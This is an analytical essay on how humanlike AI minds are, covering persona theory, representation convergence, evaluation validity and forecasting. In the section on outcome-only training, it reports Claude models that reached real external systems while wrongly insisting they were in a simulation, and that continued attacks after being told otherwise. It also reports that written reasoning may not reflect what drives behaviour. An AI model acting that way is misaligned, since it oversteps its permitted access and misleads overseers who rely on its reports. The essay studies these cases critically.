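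It also means the theory predicts humanlike intentions but not humanlike abilities, so it could be entirely right about the assistant's character even if the assistant's strengths and weaknesses remained very unlike a person's.

### Do different origins produce different minds?

In his November 2025 blog post *The space of minds*, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy argues that AI is strange because the pressures that shaped it differ from those that shaped animals. Evolution favoured animals that survived and reproduced in a dangerous, social world. It gave them fear, anger, curiosity and a desire for status, and they devote much of their brainpower to understanding one another. Language models first learn to imitate text. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for solving set problems, and companies keep the versions that attract the most users. Karpathy expects this to produce a mind that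 craves approval and guesses what a task rewards.

He explains AI models' uneven abilities the same way. An animal has to cope with many kinds of challenge, because failing at one can kill it. Models don't face that pressure, so a model can be good at other tasks and still be unable to count the letters in "strawberry".

This exaggerates the difference. Evolution didn't test our ancestors on most tasks either, which is why people are so bad at multiplying long numbers in their heads. Different pressures can also lead to similar results, as when octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved camera-like eyes. And the pressures on AI are partly human, since people wrote the text and give the approval. Karpathy concedes that language models are still rooted in human culture, which makes this "first contact" with a non-animal intelligence confusing.

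He calls these systems "ghosts" rather than animals. But in an October 2025 interview, excerpted on programmer Simon Willison's blog, he says developers could and should make them more animal-like over time. His argument therefore applies more to AI's starting point than to its eventual form.

The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas puts more weight on what living and artificial minds have in common. In Antikythera's *Other Minds*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, he says that we are all, in some sense, "just running programs". One of his examples is a digger wasp that leaves a paralysed cricket outside her burrow while she checks inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches, she drags it back and checks again, and she may repeat this dozens of times. People who see this loop stop thinking of the wasp as intelligent, although only their knowledge of her has changed.

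He also describes *Portia*, a jumping spider that stalks other spiders along routes that can take an hour and put the prey out of sight. He argues that artificial networks could in principle do all of this, because each ability can be expressed as a mathematical function and networks can approximate any function. He doesn't claim that existing systems work like brains, and he calls AlphaGo "very different from the brain", partly because it kept no memory of its plans between moves. It could play an unusual move to set up a brilliant one, then fail to find the brilliant one later.

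A network that can approximate a function won't necessarily learn it in training, or compute it the way a spider does. Pierucci and colleagues use similar theorems for nearly the opposite purpose, to show that a network's design doesn't force it to use human concepts. Both points are correct, so we can't use the theorems to predict which way AI will develop.

### When training rewards only results

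Reinforcement learning could make AI less like us, because it usually rewards a right answer regardless of how the model reached it. Claude's odd way of adding two numbers shows that even a network trained largely on human text can find its own method. Other networks have started from random values and learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that any goals such a program has can't come from a human character.

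Language can drift too. Pierucci and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela took AI agents that had learned to communicate in human language and rewarded them only for success at a task that didn't depend on good language. Unless the researchers added constraints on grammar and meaning, the agents' messages moved away from ordinary language while remaining useful to the agents.

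Pachocki doubts that a well-meaning character can withstand enough of this training. He warns that a model that gets a lot of practice at very hard goals can learn to adapt its good-sounding thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. He thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model, which he doesn't name.

Some incidents with Claude fit his description. Anthropic had told several Claude models that they were in simulated networks without internet access, but faults in the setup let the models reach other organisations' real systems. As Pierucci and colleagues recount, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it wasn't. Another model concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet. Anthropic described this as biased reasoning towards a conclusion that let the model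 continue its task.

People reason this way too, so the incidents are better evidence of a flawed character than of an alien one. More troublingly, making the real situation clearer didn't reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic now cautions against inferring what Claude believed from its written reasoning alone. If that reasoning doesn't control what a model does, we can learn little about how the model works from its humanlike style. Pachocki reports that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on written reasoning, partly because newer models can do much more without writing anything out.

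### Is there an alien behind the character?

Marks and colleagues contrast the "shoggoth" view, in which the network has goals of its own, with an "operating system" view, in which the network only simulates characters and all the goals belong to them. They also describe a possibility in between, in which a simple mechanism chooses which character to simulate.

Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A company trains the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to switch from Alice to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob wouldn't be lying, but the system as a whole would be deceiving its users.

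An experiment by Marks and colleagues bears on these views. They wrote a message in which a user says a coin flip will decide the assistant's task. Heads means a probability question about dice, and tails means helping to poison a city's water supply. They stopped the message just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's text. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The same model before its later training typically gave each result about a 50% probability across many variations of the experiment.

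So the later-trained model doesn't predict text neutrally, even when writing someone else's words. But the preference it showed was the assistant's, so the assistant's character may have influenced the rest of the text, which the operating system view allows. Evidence for a shoggoth would have to show a lasting goal that the assistant doesn't share.

Companies greatly expanded later training in 2025. Marks and colleagues didn't notice their theory becoming a worse guide to AI behaviour, though they didn't measure this. They think the theory could become much less useful as such training grows, especially if AI does work with no human precedent, such as running hundreds of factories at once. But training data now includes text about earlier chatbots, which gives new models a ready-made character to learn. This might keep AI assistants recognisable, but partly by making them resemble older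 AI assistants rather than people.

### Do capable models converge?

AI might also become familiar without copying people. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that capable networks converge on a shared representation of the world, whatever data they learn from. Its main evidence is that vision models and language models agree more with each other about which things are similar as they get larger. If the world leads networks towards one representation, it may have led human brains towards it as well.

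To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers give the vision model some pictures and the language model their captions. Each model turns each picture or caption into a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in space. Because the two networks organize information differently, researchers can't compare them one artificial neuron at a time, but they can compare the two arrangements of points in several ways.

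One way to compare a vision model with a language model is to check whether they place the same items close together. For each picture, researchers find the ten nearest pictures in the vision model's space. They then find the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model's space, and count how many belong to those ten pictures. With 1,024 picture-caption pairs, chance alone gives an overlap of about 1%.

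Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole arrangement of items in two models. For each model, researchers make a table of how similar every item is to every other. They then calculate how well the two tables match, much like a correlation, with a score of 1 for a perfect match.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can score higher for reasons unrelated to agreement. One is their width, the number of values they use for each item. When that number is large compared with the number of items, two unrelated networks both tend to treat every item as similar only to itself, so their tables match. For lists of random numbers, the CKA score is roughly d/(n + d), where d is the number of values per item and n is the number of items. If both are 1,000, two networks with nothing in common will score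 about 0.5.

The other reason is depth. A network processes information in layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other, then report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, while two with 40 layers each allow 1,600. Deeper networks therefore have more chances to get a high score by luck.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, then reran the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times to see how high a score chance could produce. They set a threshold that only about 5% of these chance scores exceeded, and rescaled the real scores so that the threshold became 0 and a perfect match stayed at 1. For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 gives a calibrated score of (0.6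 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Better language models therefore match vision models more closely on which things are close neighbours, but the evidence that they share an overall arrangement is much weaker. The distances between neighbours also differ between the two kinds of model.

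### How much do the models share?

The correction may have gone too far. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibrating the best match across layers can remove a real trend. In one family of language models, this calibration changed the measured trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85. When the researchers chose a middle or final layer in advance, calibration didn't reverse the trend. Convergence in the overall arrangement has therefore been neither proven nor refuted.

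*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure overall agreement without relying on exact distances. It draws the shortest set of links that connects all the items in each model's space, then counts the links that two models share. More capable models shared more links. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this result mostly repeats the one about neighbours.

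A more serious challenge is that the models' agreement may depend on how few items are compared. Among 1,024 pictures, two models may agree on a car's neighbours just because there are few other vehicles to choose from. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) increased the number to 15 million, and the overlap for one pair of models fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. With so many items, a vision model might pick cars in the same pose, while a language model picks captions that name the same make.

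Part of the fall in overlap comes from a stricter test, since the ten nearest of 15 million items are much closer than the ten nearest of 1,024. The overlap stays steady if a neighbourhood always contains 1% of the items. But two vision models, or two language models, kept agreeing in the larger comparisons. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but not fine detail. Koepke and colleagues also found that the benefit of a stronger language model levels off among recent models.

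They prefer to think of each model as having its own *Umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as one kind of animal perceives it. A tick's world consists largely of warmth and a bat's of echoes, and such worlds can overlap without becoming the same.

### Converging on us?

None of these comparisons includes people, so even perfect agreement between models wouldn't show that they agree with people. For instance, image classifiers with different designs have learned to use the same faint patterns in photos, even though people barely respond to those patterns.

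Brain recordings could provide the missing comparison. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the Platonic hypothesis to predict how well models will match these recordings. If models and brains are approaching the same representation, larger models should match brain activity better, and so should models trained on more kinds of task or on both pictures and text. Pierucci and colleagues cite a related proposal, that features shared by independently trained networks are more likely to match human brain responses than features peculiar to one network. Good evidence for this would greatly strengthen the case for familiarity, because it would connect what models have in common with what they share with us.

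Such studies need the same care as comparisons between models. Gröger and colleagues cite earlier work in which the choice of measure changed which models looked most brainlike. They also point to methods that exaggerate the match when a network has many dimensions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some apparent alignment between models may come from spurious correlations rather than a shared reality.

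A real match with people could also come from the training data. People choose which photos to take and write the captions, so vision and language models may converge on our view of the world rather than on the world itself. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that models of an environment gradually converged on a shared structure even when they started from different vision networks, though their designs limited how far they converged. But those vision networks had already learned from pictures, so the result doesn't rule out human influence.

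### Distinctions that people can't describe

Models could even converge on xeno-representations, which are distinctions that people have no adequate concept for. Pierucci and colleagues argue that there are more possible distinctions than possible descriptions, but their strict proof applies to an idealised network with infinitely many states.

A real network has a finite but enormous number of states. A network of forty on-off switches has about 1.1 trillion. A property of that network, in the broadest sense, is any group of those states. To describe a typical group, you would have to go through all 1.1 trillion states and say which belong to it, because no shorter rule would pick them out.

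But a typical group is an arbitrary collection that is useless to a network. Any distinction that a real network uses has a finite description, because the network's program and adjustable values specify it. The counting argument therefore shows that far more distinctions are possible than people could describe, but not that models use any of the indescribable ones. It also doesn't settle the question that matters, which is whether people can understand the distinctions that models do use.

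Only experiments can, and Pierucci and colleagues suggest three requirements for a convincing case:

- Researchers can find the same internal pattern repeatedly, in many contexts.
- Changing the pattern has a specific and repeatable effect on what the model does.
- Descriptions in human terms keep failing, although the pattern itself is stable.

The examples are hypothetical. In one, researchers gradually shift a model's activity from its representation of love towards its representation of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of mathematical proof. Each representation is a list of numbers, so there is always a halfway point between them, but it only matters if it has some stable effect on the model.

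The last requirement is the hardest to establish, because a good description may exist that nobody has thought of yet. A representation also isn't alien just because we lack a word for it. People have trouble describing smells, but one network learned to arrange odorous molecules on a map that predicts how distantly related animals respond to them, in their noses, brains and behaviour. The map may be hard to put into words, but it captures something these animals share.

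So far, researchers have mostly found familiar concepts inside language models. This is weaker evidence that AI minds resemble ours than it seems, because researchers usually start with a human concept, such as refusal or deception, and search for it. Marks and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own evidence, since features from human text may be easier to interpret than features a model learns later.

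### What would settle the question?

Researchers could examine a model at several points during reinforcement learning. If few new features appeared and the assistant's character still predicted what the model did in unfamiliar situations, the persona theory would pass a hard test. If many new features appeared and caused behaviour that no plausible character would show, AI minds would be becoming less like ours. The researchers would need to record their predictions beforehand, so that nobody could later dismiss every surprise as the model playing its character badly.

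Researchers could test convergence by asking both people and models which two of three pictures are most alike, using enough pictures to test fine detail as well as broad categories. If better models came to agree with people about as well as people agree with one another, AI would be growing more familiar on that task. If the models agreed more and more among themselves while their agreement with people stalled, they would be converging on something other than human judgment.

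Models trained without human writing, captions or ratings would help separate the influence of the world from that of people. Robots could gather the data with cameras and other sensors, so that people didn't choose what to photograph. If such models still came to match human judgements, AI minds wouldn't have to copy us to resemble us. If only models trained on human text matched those judgements, their resemblance to us might fade as they learned more from other sources.

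A single well-tested xeno-representation would prove that they exist, but not that they matter much. To learn how much they matter, researchers would need to search a model without starting from a list of human concepts, then measure how much of its behaviour depends on patterns they can't explain. A model with a few such patterns that rarely affect its behaviour would be much less alien than one that relies on them for most of its decisions.

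## What can a test show about an AI system?

Patients assume that a doctor who has passed her medical exams can also follow a conversation and remember what they told her a minute ago. The exams didn't test this, but people who pass them can nearly always do it. We can't assume the same of an AI system that passes, because its abilities don't come in the same combinations as ours.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that sceptics can't use one bizarre mistake, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle, to show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that enthusiasts can't use a high IQ score to show that it has a humanlike range of abilities. A mistake that no person would make would mean that the system was far less intelligent than we are if intelligence were a single quantity, but if intelligence consists of many separate abilities, the mistake shows only a weakness in some of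 them.

### How much can you learn from one result?

Simple arithmetic shows why the same test result can mean more for a person than for a machine. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that someone is "broadly able", meaning good at most tasks on some agreed list, and they then pass a hard exam. If 90 out of 100 broadly able people pass and only 10 out of 100 others do, then 90 of the 100 people who passed are broadly able, so a pass raises the probability from 50% to 90%.

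Now imagine 200 AI systems, half of them broadly able. Again 90 of the broadly able ones pass, but so do 80 of the others, perhaps because companies trained them on similar questions. Broadly able systems account for only 90 of the 170 passes, so a pass raises the probability that a system is broadly able from 50% to just 53%.

The same method works for failing an easy question:

| Result | Chance if broadly able | Chance if not | Probability of being broadly able afterwards |
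|---|---|---|---|
| Person passes the exam | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| AI passes the exam | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Person fails an easy question | 1% | 30% | 3% |
| AI fails an easy question | 20% | 40% | 33% |

These figures are made up, and the real ones depend on the test and on what "broadly able" means. But they show why you need to know both how often able test-takers pass, which is 90% here for both people and AI, and how often the others do. Psychologists have a century of data on this for people. For AI, the strong correlations between models' benchmark scores suggest that a model that does well on one written test will probably do well on similar tests, but they provide little evidence about very different tasks.

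Chilson and Schwitzgebel overstate their rule when they say sceptics can't use a bizarre failure as evidence at all. In the example, the AI's failure lowers the probability from 50% to 33%, so it is evidence, but far too weak to settle the matter.

The rule also applies only to what you can infer about other tasks. A system that breaks into one well-protected computer network has shown that it can do at least that, even if it does badly at everything else.

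### Do language models already have human-level intelligence?

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that language models already have human-level intelligence. According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post about the comment on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary and that no single test is decisive, but they argue that evidence accumulates, as it does when we judge other people.

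Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego describes the three levels of evidence that Chen and colleagues use. The lowest is adequate conversation, as in the Turing test. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues say the leading models have reached the first two levels and point out that few people reach the third. They also argue that an AI system needs neither perfection nor a body to count as intelligent, since no person is perfect and Stephen Hawking's disability didn't make him less intelligent.

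Weak evidence does accumulate. If one exam pass raises the probability that an AI is broadly able from 50% to 53%, then 19 passes on unrelated tests raise it to 90%, a level a person reaches with one pass. But if the same kind of training helped the system with all 19 tests, the later passes add little.

Chen and colleagues also say that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we have for models. This is reasonable, because a person who can hold a sensible conversation can almost always do many other things. The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a related point in the Daily Nous discussion. We can tell at a glance that something in a grocery store is fruit, but a glance would no longer be enough if we knew that many people were making convincing fakes. Similarly, it matters whether a human brain or a computer produced an answer. Maudlin doesn't think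 this is a bias towards humans, because he would more readily trust the same behaviour from a silicon-based alien that had evolved.

Maudlin also revives an old objection to the Turing test. A big enough look-up table could contain a good reply to every possible message, but nobody would call the table intelligent, so good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence. In practice, such a table might have to be larger than the visible universe, so a tester can rule out any real table by asking enough new questions. Maudlin replies that language models already prove that a much smaller unintelligent system can give mostly good answers, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

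Another philosopher in the discussion, Daniel Story, objects that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for a body as biased towards humans. They need to explain why controlling a body doesn't count as a cognitive task, because if it does, a chatbot lacks one of our main abilities. Will Conner argues that general intelligence may require a system to form its own goals in new situations. Chen and colleagues answer that the Oracle of Delphi, understood as something that gives accurate answers only when asked, would still be intelligent. This is a good reply about intelligence but a weaker one about *general* intelligence, because much human work consists of noticing problems that nobody has asked about.

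Both objections are about which tasks belong on the list. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the comment, similarly describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag" of abilities, so that the answer to the question is yes in one sense and no in another. Melanie Mitchell would put more on the list than most AI companies do. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026), she says that cognitive scientists consider intelligence much broader than solving tasks.

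The sharpest criticism of the evidence itself comes from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*. They argue that benchmarks test narrow skills under tidy conditions and that companies increasingly train models on material similar to the tests. They also describe a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as people but by different criteria, which a test that counted only verdicts would have missed. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people often withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident answers.

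They also discount AI's solutions to open mathematics problems, because the solutions mostly recombined existing techniques and some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. The second reason is now much weaker, because 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were solved within six months during the later wave of AI results. But mathematics is only one field, and by the two-way rule, success in it doesn't show that the same system could manage a hospital ward.

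People on both sides still rely on single examples. In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, one reader cites a test by Gary Smith, a statistician, who asked chatbots to draw a possum with a certain number of body parts labelled. They drew the animal quite well but placed the labels more or less at random, with "ear" pointing to a foot, for example. The reader takes this as a sign that language models know only text, not the world. Another reader replies that companies had added separate vision components to the models, and expects the problem to disappear within one to three years. One drawing can't show which reader is right about the cause of the failure.

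### When a failure comes from the test

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the correct form. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers comparing people with machines have neglected this distinction, although psychologists who study babies and animals depend on it.

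When psychologists showed babies an object that seemed to float in mid-air, the babies stared at it for longer than at one resting on a surface, apparently because they expected it to fall. So babies may drop their toys because they can't control their hands very well, rather than because they know nothing about gravity.

Making allowances can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because they can't make the sounds, so researchers had people raise a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky and teach him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, so his vocal tract wasn't the only obstacle.

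Firestone calls such comparisons "species-fair". For AI, he suggests giving machines human limitations, giving people the machines' limitations, or adapting the task to suit each. The earlier experiment with blurred pictures gave the model a human limitation, which made its mistakes more like ours.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They use "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always shows a missing ability. The failure may have another cause, such as an extra demand in the question. For example, researchers can ask a model which of two sentences is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and tell it to reply with a number, or they can check which sentence the model gives a higher probability. The second method often gives better results, because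 the model doesn't also have to answer a question about grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model with only its initial training may be unable to answer in the required format when a test asks what a character with a false belief will do. The probabilities it gives to different endings may still show that it has kept track of the belief.

People and models may also get different amounts of help on a test. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. But the people had been given instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had been given no examples. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples, they did as well as people or better.

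Sometimes a model needs more computation before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf describe one that had to complete a sentence about putting glow sticks in jars. The writer needed larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to identify what. It favoured "jars" after a few rounds of internal processing, but correctly favoured "glow sticks" after more rounds. Earlier learning can also interfere with a newer skill. A small network can learn a general method for a kind of addition and still give wrong answers for a while because of answers it memorised earlier.

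In the possum test, a tester could ask the chatbot to say in words where the ears are, or to label a photograph instead of its own drawing. If it succeeded, its earlier mistake would be due to how it draws or places labels, not to what it knows about possums.

How much this matters depends on why you are testing. A publisher who needs labelled diagrams can't use the chatbot either way. But it matters a great deal to someone checking for a dangerous ability, because a better prompt or an extra tool might reveal that ability after the system is on sale.

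### When a success comes from a shortcut

Good results can mislead too. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), Mitchell describes a network that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, but relied partly on rulers to do it. Doctors had often placed a ruler beside the malignant lesions in the training photos, so the network was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photo included a ruler.

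The essay challenges the kind of evidence that Chen and colleagues use, though it doesn't mention their *Nature* comment. Mitchell points out that tests designed for people rest on unstated assumptions, for example that the test-taker hasn't memorised large parts of the internet. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, but much worse on later ones. Its training data probably included many of the earlier problems, or very similar ones.

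Mitchell also describes a study by Apple researchers, who added irrelevant details to simple maths problems. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect how many he has, but models did substantially worse on problems with such details. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how often current ones make this mistake. The method is still useful for testing whether a system has solved a problem or recognised its usual wording.

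An unfamiliar method isn't necessarily a shortcut. Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a model lacks real ability just because it doesn't solve a problem as people do. A system that has only memorised a huge list of sums can't add, because it will fail on any sum that isn't in the list. But Claude's odd way of adding 36 and 59 should count as real ability if it also works for sums that Claude has never seen.

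It is often hard to say how new a question has to be. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mention pigeons that learned to pick out photographs with people in them and could then do so with photographs they hadn't seen. The new photographs rule out memorization, but the pigeons could have been using some visual pattern without knowing what a person is. To find out, researchers would need pictures that contain the pattern but no person, or a person but not the pattern.

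### Does "strange intelligence" excuse every failure?

If defenders of an AI system can blame any failure on the test and any odd mistake on the strangeness of the system's mind, no result can count against it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) raises a similar objection to calling language models an "alien intelligence". It calls the label "an almost complete dodge" of most of the philosophical questions and recommends resisting it until someone explains how to evaluate the differences inside such systems.

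The complaint is fair when people use the label to end an argument, but a proper excuse leads to predictions that can turn out wrong. In one kind of puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, and the test-taker has to change MNO in the same way. The last letter moves two places along the alphabet, so the answer is MNQ. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person at puzzles like this. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then found that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet, and took this as evidence that they lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting, which models do badly without a tool such as a program they can run. People also have to keep track of the steps, but they can look back at the alphabet.

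If Webb and colleagues are right, a counting tool should remove most of the difficulty, and the models should do well at equally unfamiliar analogies that need no counting. The models should also struggle to count places in a shuffled alphabet even when there is no analogy to solve. If they still failed with the tool, trouble with counting would not explain their failure, just as Nim's failure to master signing showed that lacking the right vocal tract was not his only obstacle.

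A broadly able AI system with strange intelligence may make an occasional absurd mistake. But a high rate of such mistakes can be strong evidence against broad ability, even when each mistake alone is weak evidence. Suppose, as before, that broadly able systems fail 20% of easy questions and others fail 40%. You initially think a system is 50% likely to be broadly able, and you give it 20 varied easy questions. The probability rises to 86% if it fails four and falls to 11% if it fails eight.

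This calculation assumes that the failures are independent. If the 20 questions are close copies, failing eight may reveal only one weakness, and the probability should stay much nearer to 33%. Testers therefore need questions that differ in important ways.

### How to build a better test

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an AI system can plan its nurses' shifts. It could give the system last month's staff list and see whether it produces a good rota, but the hospital would learn very little from one success or failure.

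The hospital should start by defining the job and the abilities it requires, such as understanding nurses' requests, following the rules on working hours, adding up those hours and revising the plan when someone falls ill. Many test designers skip part of this step. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences to assess their construct validity, which is how far a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined that ability, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

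Next, the hospital needs a varied set of problems that represent the real work, including quiet weeks, holidays and sudden absences. Problems chosen because they are easy to find can be misleading. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a maths exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score won't predict how well it handles larger numbers. The hospital should also write new problems and keep some private, so that no system can have seen them in training.

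The hospital should then make several versions of each problem. If changing the nurses' names or the order of their requests affects the quality of the rota, the system may be relying on a shortcut. If a rule change calls for a different rota but the system produces the old one, it has probably recognised the problem without reading it properly. To check whether a failure comes from the test, the hospital can remove one demand at a time. If the system fails with a long chain of emails but succeeds when the same requests are in a table, its weakness is reading the emails rather than planning.

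Each version needs repeated trials, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the best models' scores fell by about ten points when they had to be right every time. The hospital also needs enough problems to tell a real difference from luck. If a system gets 80 out of 100 independent problems right, its true success rate could easily be anywhere from about 72% to 88%, so a rival that gets 85 may be no better. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with estimates of uncertainty or statistical tests for comparing results.

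The hospital should report the results as a capability profile, with separate scores for reading requests, following rules, arithmetic and revising plans. It should also examine the mistakes, because a system that occasionally gives someone an unpopular shift could have the same average score as one that occasionally leaves a ward with no nurses. Experienced planners should take the same test under the same conditions, so that the hospital doesn't hold the system to a standard that people don't meet. Only about a third of the reviewed benchmarks included a human comparison.

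Finally, the hospital has to check whether the scores predict anything outside the test. It could let several systems draft rotas for a few months, with a person approving each one, and see whether the systems with higher scores need fewer corrections. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks, and only about half of the papers gave any evidence that their test was valid. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out newer tests and many of AI companies' own tests.

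Dhar and colleagues did this kind of check with the ARC puzzles, which many people treat as a test of intelligence. They compared models' ARC scores with their rankings on LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by people's preferences, and found that models with higher ARC scores didn't necessarily rank higher there. Popularity is an imperfect measure of usefulness, since people may prefer flattering answers, but the mismatch is still a reason not to choose a chatbot by its puzzle score.

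Kearns carried out a more systematic check on the reasoning questions described earlier. He used models' scores on some sets of questions to estimate their underlying capabilities, then tried to predict their scores on sets he had held back. His preferred analysis, which also allows for measurement error, predicted the held-back scores better than an existing method that doesn't. But the held-back questions were benchmark questions too, so someone would have to repeat the check with real work before an employer could rely on it.

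## How well can people forecast what AI will be able to do?

People have forecast the overall trend in AI abilities fairly well. They are worse at predicting where a particular system will fail, and the trend alone doesn't show when a particular ability will arrive. For example, after a hospital chooses an AI system to plan shifts, its staff have to predict how the system will handle next week's rota, and its managers have to guess what next year's systems will do.

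### Guessing the next answer

Most people decide whether to rely on a chatbot by asking it a few questions and inferring from its answers what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make this inference. Participants in an online survey estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these before-and-after judgements, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

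For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change what people expected of the other. So the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs that would change people's minds, and put more of those in the survey. They also used the model to simulate people's reactions to new pairs, and it predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

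People can get more wrong answers from a more capable model because they overestimate what it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn before multivariable. Someone who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with all three subjects. If they ask equal numbers of questions on each, a third of the answers will be wrong. Someone with the weaker model will use it only for arithmetic and get no wrong answers.

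Vafa and colleagues used the simulated reactions to compare how well eight real models fit people's expectations. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569 out of 1, when a person would use a model for any question it seemed more than 50% likely to get right. When the person wanted 99% confidence, as someone might with medical advice, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored highest, at 0.392.

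This is thin evidence that capable models are worse for high-stakes work. At the 99% level, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted a model on the questions it got wrong, and the gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is only a point or two of extra trust. Making fewer mistakes also barely improves GPT-4's score. A fairer conclusion is that GPT-4's greater ability didn't make its remaining mistakes any easier to foresee. All eight models are now old, and people have had years to get used to chatbots, so the effect's size may have changed.

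Employees may be bad at predicting what an unfamiliar AI system can do, but they know what their own work requires, so Prunty and colleagues asked them only about that. The researchers argue that a weaker system whose failures follow a clear pattern can be more useful than a stronger one that fails unpredictably, because people know when to check the weaker one.

### When reliability is hidden

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, turns this into an economic model. He compares an AI system to a bridge. The pylons are tasks for which the system has the answer, and the planks between them are tasks for which it has to estimate the answer from the nearest ones it has. Longer planks sag more, which represents estimates becoming less reliable as the known answers get farther apart.

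Suppose the gaps between a bridge's pylons alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average gap is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance in the 8-metre gaps, so the average gap they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A person who can tolerate an average of 6 metres would be right to stay off the bridge, even though the engineer's figure of 5 makes it look safe. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If the pylons stand at random places, the average gap a walker experiences is twice the average gap between pylons.

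In the full model, a guess at distance x from one end of a gap of length L has an expected squared error of x(L − x)/L. This error is zero at each pylon, greatest in the middle of the gap, and L/6 on average. Users know the overall average error but can't see where the pylons are, so they have to accept or refuse the whole bridge.

Someone who knows which tasks an AI system handles reliably can benefit from it even if using it for every task isn't worthwhile. For example, suppose a system is always right on 80 out of 100 tasks and right half the time on the other 20, so its overall accuracy is 90%. A right answer saves $10 and a wrong one costs $200. Someone who uses the system for all 100 tasks gains $900 and loses $2,000, for a net loss of $1,100. Someone who knows which 80 tasks are safe and uses it only for those gains $800.

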